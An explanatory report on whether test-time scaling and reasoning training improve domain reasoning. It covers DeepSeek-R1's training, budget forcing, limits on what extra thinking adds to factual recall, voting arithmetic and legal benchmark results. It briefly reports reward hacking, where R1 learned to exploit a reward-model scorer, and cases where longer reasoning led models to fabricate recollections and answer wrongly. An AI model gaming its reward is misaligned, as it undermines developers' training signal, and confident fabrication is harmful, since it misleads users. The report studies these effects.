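# Does test-time scaling improve domain reasoning? Reasoning models and general language models on expert tasks

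## How reasoning models differ from general models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A general model lacks this training and answers directly. Reasoning models tend to do better when they use more computation to answer a question. Increasing this computation without changing the model's weights is called test-time scaling. Reasoning training and test-time scaling have together brought large gains in competition mathematics and programming since OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

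It is much less clear how far those gains extend to law, medicine, finance and actuarial work. The open questions are whether reasoning models handle specialists' questions better than general models do, whether more thinking time helps, and whether any advantage lasts as general models improve.

### Recall, application and judgement

In an invented tax question, a graphic designer buys a van for 30,000 in April and asks how much she can deduct from this calendar year's income. Her country lets a business deduct the price of a vehicle in equal parts over five years, but only for the months it owns the vehicle and only in proportion to how much of the driving is for business. She drives to clients most days, and on most of those days she drops her children at school on the way.

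The answer depends first on recall. A model that recalls a four-year rule instead of a five-year one will get the figure wrong however carefully it calculates. The next step is to apply the rule. Spreading 30,000 over five years gives 6,000 a year, or 4,500 for the nine months from April to December. If 80% of the driving is for business, the deduction is 3,600. The business share is partly a matter of judgement, because it depends on whether a detour past the school turns a client visit into a private trip. A strict reading might put the share at 60% and the deduction at 2,700. Two competent accountants could disagree, and a good answer would include that caveat and a question about the designer's mileage log.

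Working in steps clearly suits the part of a task that involves applying rules, but it cannot supply a rule the model never learned. Whether it helps with judgement is still an open question.

### Why written steps add computation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, a model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers once. A model that must state the designer's deduction immediately has very few passes to do the division, the month count and the percentage. If it first writes "6,000 a year", that figure becomes part of the text, and the next pass can use it.

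*Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) estimates how many extra tokens a model needs for a task whose operations must follow one another. A model with L layers can do only L of these operations in one pass, but an intermediate token can save the work done so far, so about D/L extra tokens are enough for D operations. A 60-layer model would therefore need about five extra tokens for 300 successive operations. The paper's tokens are dense internal representations that hold much more than a written word, so a chain of thought in plain text will need more tokens.

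*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) applies complexity theory to transformers, the standard design for language models. It reports that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In experiments, chains of thought sharply raised accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each operation needs the previous result.

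What a transformer can compute also depends on the length of its chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a chain growing only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. A chain that grows in proportion to the input adds a clear new ability, and one of polynomial length lets the transformer solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Transformers can also perform extra sequential steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews "looped" transformers, which do this by running the same layers repeatedly.

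These theorems describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but they do not guarantee that a given model will write useful steps. Prompting was the first way to get models to write such steps, and training came later.

### From prompting to training

Language models were first made to reason step by step through prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before a question, each with its intermediate steps written out, and the model imitated the format. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had specialised training and a separate program to check its answers. Self-consistency, also from 2022, extended this method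 by sampling several chains of reasoning for the same question and keeping the most common final answer.

Neither technique changes the model's weights. OpenAI did change the weights of o1, using large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and made its weights public. R1 performed about as well as o1 on mathematics, and its training method is the best documented of the early reasoning models.

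### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a trial model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

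For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule-based program rewarded a correct final answer, and gave equal weight to a reward for putting the chain of thought and the answer between the right markers. In mathematics the program compared the answer with a reference, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Nothing scored the intermediate steps themselves. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

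advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training shifts the model towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

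R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Voting among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not asked for longer ones. Part of this growth came from a higher limit. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

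R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and did poorly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore built R1 itself in four stages.

1. In the "cold start", DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long chains. These were correct R1-Zero solutions that people and a language model had rewritten in a readable, conversational style.
2. A round of reinforcement learning on reasoning questions followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
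3. The resulting model answered a large set of questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 of them. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other everyday tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the lot.
4. The last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable rewards with scores from reward models, which are separate networks that estimate how helpful or safe an answer is. DeepSeek used those scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use taught the model to exploit the scorer.

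The scores after each stage show that stage's effect. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas, including law and health. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows format instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures a model's win rate on open-ended requests, with another language model as judge.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (general model, same base) | 39.2 | 75.9 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
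| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 68.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 83.8 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 83.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored twice as high as the general model in mathematics but lower on MMLU-Pro. Within this one training project, the model that was better at reasoning was worse at professional subjects.

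The choice of training questions matters for specialist work. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Health and medicine fall into an "other" group that makes up 7.3% of the science set, and there are no categories for law, tax or finance. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them. A rule-based reward could score the designer's 3,600 if someone had fixed the business share in advance, but it has no reference answer for the school run. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that where no reliable reward exists, as in writing, scaling up pure reinforcement learning "remains an open challenge".

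DeepSeek also used R1 for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's output. It fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A small model can therefore become a reasoning model with fairly little compute once a large one exists to imitate.

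Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told journal referees that R1 did not learn from OpenAI's reasoning examples. They do acknowledge that web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI models. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, before o1 existed. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The method evidently works without o1's reasoning chains to imitate, at least on mathematics.

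### Three ways to add computation

A trained model can use more computation on a question in several ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by where the computation goes.

Sequential scaling uses all the test-time compute for one chain of reasoning, which the model extends, checks and revises. This is simple to run, but if the model misinterprets the question at the start, it can recover only by detecting its own mistake.

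Parallel scaling produces several complete answers and then chooses one. Majority voting, the rule behind self-consistency, takes the most frequent answer, while best-of-N takes the answer that a scoring program or a second model rates highest. Voting works when a computer can tell whether two answers agree, which is easy with numbers but hard with letters of tax advice. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* that this limits its use on open-ended tasks. Choosing the right answer is generally the weak point of parallel scaling. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sampled answer, keeps rising as more answers are sampled, but Xia and colleagues report that accuracy after voting or scoring tends to level off.

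The remaining approach searches over partial solutions. The system starts several chains of reasoning, scores them before they are finished, drops the weak ones and continues the promising ones. If a chain uses the wrong write-off period, for example, the system might drop it before working out the rest. DeepSeek tried to train R1 with this kind of search and gave up, because text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position, and a model that reliably scores half-finished reasoning is hard to train.

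### Budget forcing

The simplest demonstration of sequential scaling is s1, from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 difficult questions with chains of thought from a Google reasoning model. That took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They then controlled the length of its thinking from outside, a technique they call budget forcing:

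1. The model starts its chain of thought, and a program counts the tokens.
2. If the chain reaches the upper limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to give its best answer so far.
3. If the model tries to stop while the experimenter wants more thinking, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait" to the chain.
4. The model carries on from "Wait", usually by rechecking its work. The program can repeat this several times before it lets the model answer.

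In one example, a model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, counts two and would have stopped there, but the program adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

On AIME 2024, the original general model scored 26.7%, the fine-tuned model 50.0%, and the fine-tuned model with forced extra thinking 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the last gain means two more problems solved. Blocking the end marker six times did not improve the score further, and blocking it too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

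Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the rise in accuracy comes from the low end of the curve, where a tight limit cuts the model's thinking short. Any model does worse when cut off early, including models with no training on long chains, so accuracy will seem to climb as the limit loosens. Adding "Wait" to extend the thinking had much less effect. In repeated runs with four other models, two additions raised accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, and between 70% and 99% of the answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". Some answers flipped from right to wrong and back again. R1-Zero, by contrast, learned during training to write longer chains and reached scores that it could not reach before. A curve of accuracy against thinking time can thus look the same whether extra thinking raises the best score a model can reach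 or a tight limit only reduces its score at the low end.

### Two changes in one comparison

Reasoning models differ from general models in both their training and the time they spend thinking, so a comparison between them does not isolate the effect of either. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are an unusually clean pair because they share a base model, but they still differ in both ways. On the law questions in MMLU-Pro, R1 scored 66.7% and V3 55.1%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 led by only about 5 points, and V3 was ahead on the Chinese version. These results are roughly consistent with reasoning models being stronger at application than at recall. But it is unclear from the law scores whether the 11.6-point gain came from R1's training or from the longer chain of reasoning it wrote for each question. The distinction matters to buyers because they pay for thinking time on every question.

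DeepSeek tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and extra computation in mathematics. On 366 competition problems from 2024, its reasoning model R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and OpenAI's general model GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. When GPT-4o answered each problem 16 times and the final answer was chosen by vote, it used more tokens in total than R1 and hardly improved. So extra computation, at least in the form of voting, did little here without reasoning training. However, the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

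Hariri and colleagues warn that such confounding is normal, because two models may differ at once in their training examples, reasoning style, token budget and method of combining answers. The label "general model" can also be imprecise. Wu points out that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 on long chains of thought from a reasoning model.

A hybrid model can answer with or without thinking first, and the user or the software picks the mode. Alibaba's Qwen3 can switch modes this way and has a thinking budget, which limits the number of thinking tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also let users set the amount of thinking, and OpenAI's o3-mini offered effort levels from low to high. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a router that chooses a model based on the request's difficulty.

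Running a hybrid model with thinking on and off keeps the weights the same, so a difference in scores must come from the thinking, although "off" does not mean quite the same thing in every model. The test does not measure the effect of reasoning training, which the model has had in either mode. Even with thinking off, its answers may be better or worse than those of a model that never had such training.

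## What extra computation can and cannot add

Thinking longer might help a model recall the five-year rule for vans when it fails to do so at once, but only if it has learned the rule. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) proved a limit on what thinking can add to a fixed model and measured how longer thinking affected 14 reasoning models on factual questions.

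### A limit on thinking without new information

The proof concerns what Zhao and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question about such a fact has a finite list of possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. A stranger's birthday comes close to meeting this definition. So does the answer to a SimpleQA question about who received a certain engineering award in 2010, since its wording doesn't indicate the winner.

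The limit applies to any "compute-only" method. Such a method sends queries to a trained model, may base each query on earlier replies, and finally turns the whole transcript into one answer. It can read the probabilities that the model assigns to words, but it cannot look anything up or change the weights. A single long chain of thought fits this description, and so does a majority vote over many short ones. The truth can then reach the output by only one route:

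correct answer → trained model → transcript → final answer

The correct answer affects the model through its training data. After training, the model's replies depend only on its weights and the queries, and the queries depend only on the original question and the text so far. The transcript would therefore give someone who already had the weights no further information about the correct answer.

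Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit halves a list of equally likely answers. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that information can shrink along a chain like this one but cannot grow:

I(correct answer; final answer) ≤ I(correct answer; transcript) ≤ I(correct answer; model)

Fano's inequality, from the 1950s, converts this ceiling into an error rate. For m equally likely answers:

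error rate ≥ 1 − (bits held by the model + 1) ÷ log₂ m

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ m is 10. A model that has 1 bit of information about the answer must therefore fail at least 80% of the time (1 − 2/10 = 0.8), however large its thinking budget. Declining to answer counts as a failure here.

The real error rate will usually be higher than the bound. Suppose a model has stored one in ten such facts and has no information about the rest. It then has an average of 1 bit per question, but will give a wrong answer or no answer to about 90% of the questions.

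With four possible answers and 1 bit of information, the bound is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Many professional exams use four options, so the theorem is not useful for them. A model that can rule out two of the four options has exactly 1 bit, but it must still guess between the other two, with a 50% chance of error. The bound is zero partly because of a rounding step at the end of the proof. Without that step it would be about 17%, which is still too low to be very informative. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, and with ten, 1 bit gives a bound of about 40%.

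### Professional rules are not arbitrary facts

Rules in law, tax and medicine are seldom independent of each other. A model that does not recall the write-off period for vans may have learned the one for lorries, and it can make a sensible guess from that. Zhao and colleagues allow for unequal odds in an appendix, where the bound becomes

error rate ≥ (H − bits held by the model − 1) ÷ log₂ m

and H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone consults the model. Suppose one of the 1,024 answers has a 90% chance of being right and the others share the remaining 10%. H is then only about 1.5 bits. For a model that knows nothing beyond those odds, the bound falls from 90% to about 5%.

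Specialist questions, like the graphic designer's, also mix recall with application. A question is compute-limited if the model contains the relevant rule and the other information it needs, but needs computation to extract or combine them. If the model lacks the rule, the question is information-limited. Zhao and colleagues apply their theorem only to the information-limited part of a question.

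Outside observers often can't tell which kind of question a model faces, and the theorem's definition of information does not help. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, the product of two large primes already contains both primes, although finding them may take enormous computation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an alternative measure that counts only the information a limited observer can use, which computation can increase. The theorem thus limits what unlimited thinking could extract from a model's weights, but it does not show how much of that the model can produce when it answers directly.

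Search tools get around the limit. A model that can look up the tax code has a second source of information about the answer, and it can use extra computation to search more.

Reasoning training also avoids the theorem's limit, because the theorem assumes fixed weights. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning on trivia questions, with a reward based on the final answer and its format. The model's score without search on the same trivia set's test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its average chain of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, so longer thinking probably explains little of the gain. On SimpleQA, which tests more obscure facts, the score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, but the change was not statistically significant. A model of this size may not hold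 many of those facts.

### Fourteen models on three closed-book benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to distilled versions of R1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All the tasks were closed-book, so the models had no search or documents. The questions came from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. FACTS Parametric reflects what many people want to know, while FRAMES has questions that take several steps to answer, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

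Depending on the model, the researchers raised the effort level or the thinking budget, or used budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to 12 times. They told most models to answer only when sure, but omitted this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused more than 80% of the questions when given it.

More thinking hardly changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change on any benchmark. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The clearest exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. At 256 tokens they often had to stop before they had finished reasoning, so the gain looks like the low end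 of the curve Wu described for budget forcing.

Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, this rate rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini as its average reasoning chain grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for one of the distilled R1 models.

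### Willingness to answer

A model can give more wrong answers without becoming less accurate if it declines fewer questions. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model attempts multiplied by its error rate on those attempts. At low effort, GPT-5 mini answered 22% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 41% wrongly, and declined 37%. If accuracy stays flat, a 15-point rise in wrong answers can only come from questions the model declined at low effort.

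Zhao and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's answers to the same questions at low and high effort. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini showed the reverse pattern. Of the questions it answered wrongly at low effort but not at high effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort and answered the rest correctly.

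The theorem gives a reason to expect this trade-off on information-limited questions. With 1,024 possible answers and 1 bit of information, accuracy cannot exceed 20%. A model that attempts 30% of such questions must therefore get at least 10% of all the questions wrong, and one that attempts 70% must get at least 50% wrong. Longer thinking made these models attempt more questions, but the theorem does not predict that.

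In one example, gpt-oss-20b was given a question about when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI association. At low effort, it considered a few years, expressed uncertainty and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then produced supposed recollections of a list of fellows and a CV that gave the same year, and answered 2005 instead of the correct 1993. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

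They also report that wrong answers appear earlier in longer chains, 17% of the way through instead of 46%. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so wrong answers probably appeared later in them when counted in tokens.

Other tests suggest that the rise in hallucinations depends on the model and the task. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, found more hallucinations in reasoning models than in others, but no increase when a model had a larger thinking budget. One model, gpt-oss-20b, hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, although its reasoning chains at the higher settings often exceeded the token limit. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against simulated worlds whose facts the experimenters control. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate there stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no thinking to high effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose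 from 7.2% without thinking to about 8% with it.

At least one current model's accuracy also barely improves with more effort at the high end. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures factual recall in fields that include law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% at its "max" setting and 67% at "xhigh". Both settings are near the top of the range, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model gains from thinking compared with not thinking.

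### The same model with and without search

Zhao and colleagues also ran GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find information in which each question combines several clues. With a search tool, more test-time computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens, and the hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

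The contrast fits the theorem well, but it does not isolate the effect of thinking. A model with a search tool can use extra computation to run more searches, and each search may bring in new evidence. The gain of almost 12 points therefore combines the effects of better reasoning about documents and having more of them. This combined effect, which a closed-book exam would not measure, may be more relevant to a law firm or an insurer that gives its model access to files.

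### Some thinking and more thinking

Zhao and colleagues add in a footnote that switching thinking on can still help, but that the gains from further thinking level off. An appendix gives the scores. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a model with thinking off, or at GPT-5's "minimal" setting, and the second is for a short chain of thought averaging fewer than 1,000 tokens.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy (%) | SimpleQA hallucination rate (%) | FRAMES accuracy (%) |
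|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 |

GPT-5 gained 50 points on FRAMES with thinking, partly because it answered more questions. It declined 75% of them at the minimal setting and only about 20% with thinking. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58% to 81%. Qwen3-8B gained on FRAMES but not on SimpleQA, as expected of a small model that can combine facts but lacks obscure ones.

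The doubling of GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA is more surprising, because those questions mostly need a single fact and no calculation. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested whether a model had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving it the original passage up to the missing name or date. Then they asked about each fact in four ways, using two phrasings in each direction, and counted it as known only if the model was usually right on all four.

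GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts tested. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Among models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it had not stored. For large models, then, many questions that look information-limited are compute-limited. However, models may store a provision of tax law or a mortality table less reliably than facts from Wikipedia.

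To find out why thinking helps, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. The gain in coverage increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

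The content of the reasoning chain also matters. The model misidentifies the tenth king of Nepal when thinking is off, but answers correctly when it can first list the kings in order. Even with thinking off, it recovered much of the gain when the researchers gave it only the related facts from such chains, without the answer.

Recalling related facts can also reduce accuracy, because the model may make them up. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning chain checked out, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared chains for the same question. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) documents a related failure in Qwen3 models, which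 sometimes get a question right when they answer directly but wrong when they think first.

### The arithmetic of voting

Computation can also go into more samples instead of longer chains. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, independently, and is right with probability p each time. The majority is right if at least three of the five answers are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

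If a model answers a question five times independently, and each answer is right with probability p, the majority is right 68% of the time when p is 60%. When p is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the five answers is right, is still 92% in the 40% case (1 − 0.6⁵), but the right answer usually loses the vote.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows the same split in real yes-or-no decisions by a language model marking work against a list of criteria. On about 80% of the criteria, a single call was more likely to be right than wrong, and seven votes raised accuracy to 99.6%. On the other 20%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. The further fall to zero with nine votes was inevitable because the same nine calls had been used to sort the criteria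 into these two groups.

A benchmark normally contains both kinds of question, so its average score can mislead. If a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, one sample scores 60% on average and a majority vote over five samples scores 63%. With more votes, the score falls towards 50% as the majority answer becomes wrong on every hard question. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derived the conditions under which accuracy rises and then falls.

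Voting also helps little when a model's samples barely differ, and if the model always gives the same answer to a question, more samples change nothing. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two answers per question on a test set with known answers are enough to put limits on how much voting can improve accuracy. In its experiments, one model was less accurate than another on a single call but more accurate after voting, because its errors were more random.

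With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. An answer with 30% of the votes beats ten wrong answers with 7% each. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that accuracy under voting levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct, and find that this happens within a few dozen samples.

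Zhao and colleagues also tried voting on their factual questions. With 15 samples instead of one, o3-mini's accuracy did not change, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA. Hallucinations fell for all five models they tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, mostly because the models declined to answer more often. Wrong guesses may have been scattered enough to let "I don't know" win the vote. Fewer hallucinations could be worth the extra computation in medicine or law, but accuracy alone would not reveal the reduction, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues want testers to report abstentions as well.

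### Choosing the right answer

Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, can keep rising with more samples as long as the model has some chance of producing the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage eventually passed 95% on mathematics problems, while the accuracy of voting and reward-model scoring levelled off before 100 samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the samples from 8 to 16 on a hard set of geometry problems raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but a trained selector's accuracy stayed at about 38%.

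High coverage does not require knowledge. A program that guessed at random among 1,024 answers would reach 62% coverage after 1,000 guesses. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem limits the one answer a system finally returns. Choosing the right answer from the candidates requires information about which one is right.

A checker can supply this information, but its mistakes then limit accuracy. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a checker passes every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, an average of 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones will pass. A system that returns the first answer to pass will therefore be right about 53% of the time, no matter how many samples it can draw. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, in general, an imperfect checker works almost as well as a perfect one when there are few samples,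 but its false approvals become the main limit on accuracy as the number grows.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) lists signals that can do this job, including code execution, tests and proof checkers. The same kinds of signal made mathematics and programming convenient for training R1, but there is no equivalent for a letter of tax advice.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compared voting with checking on questions about cause and effect, many of which have several valid answers. For its trained models, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while a program that checked each answer against the task's rules kept finding better ones up to 32. In one subset, 11 of the 21 answers that passed the check were valid but differed from the benchmark's reference answer. Software can do similar checks for parts of professional work, such as confirming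 that a cited section of the tax code exists.

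## Reasoning and general models compared on legal and financial tasks

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Zhejiang University, reports results for nine models on the same 17 legal tasks, ten in Chinese and seven in English. Four were general models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). The other five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Zhipu's GLM-zero-preview and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Despite its title, the preprint compares models without varying the length of their reasoning.

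Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title at the EMNLP conference. It covers 12 models and adds Legal-R1, which the group trained on R1's chains of thought. The main finding in both versions is that R1 is strongest on the Chinese tasks and about level with OpenAI's o1 on the English ones.

### The tasks and scores

Some of the Chinese tasks are multiple-choice questions, including a set from the national judicial exam and a set of "multi-hop" questions that link several legal steps. Others require a model to predict a court's judgment from the facts of a case, or to pick the points in dispute from a fixed list. In the English tasks, a model has to apply a US tax statute, decide whether a past case supports a statement, or answer ethics questions from New York judges.

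Most tasks have one right answer per question and are scored by accuracy. Where the answer is a list, such as the charges against a defendant, the score is F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the model listed. If a court convicts on one charge and a model lists that charge plus a wrong one, the two shares are 50% and 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. In judgment prediction, the charges and the articles of law each count for 30% of the score, and the sentence counts for 40%.

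The preprint gives these scores, in percent:

| Task | Test size | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese multi-hop questions | 200 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 71.7 | 46.4 | 27.0 |
| Chinese judicial exam | 300 | 41.3 | 53.7 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 25.9 |
| Reciting Chinese statutes | 200 | 26.7 | 36.1 | 55.9 | 22.8 | 12.6 |
| Chinese legal calculation | 234 | 59.4 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 86.3 |
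| Judgment, one defendant | 300 | 65.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 59.6 |
| Judgment, several defendants (CMDL dataset) | 300 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 68.5 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Points in dispute | 200 | 34.7 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| Matching a defence to a claim | 200 | 66.0 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 66.8 | 52.8 |
| Applying a US tax statute | 272 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| US Supreme Court holdings | 172 | 84.3 | 77.2 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 73.5 |
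| Does a case support a statement? | 108 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 61.1 |
| New York judicial ethics | 292 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 66.8 |
| European human rights arguments | 200 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 66.5 |

### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

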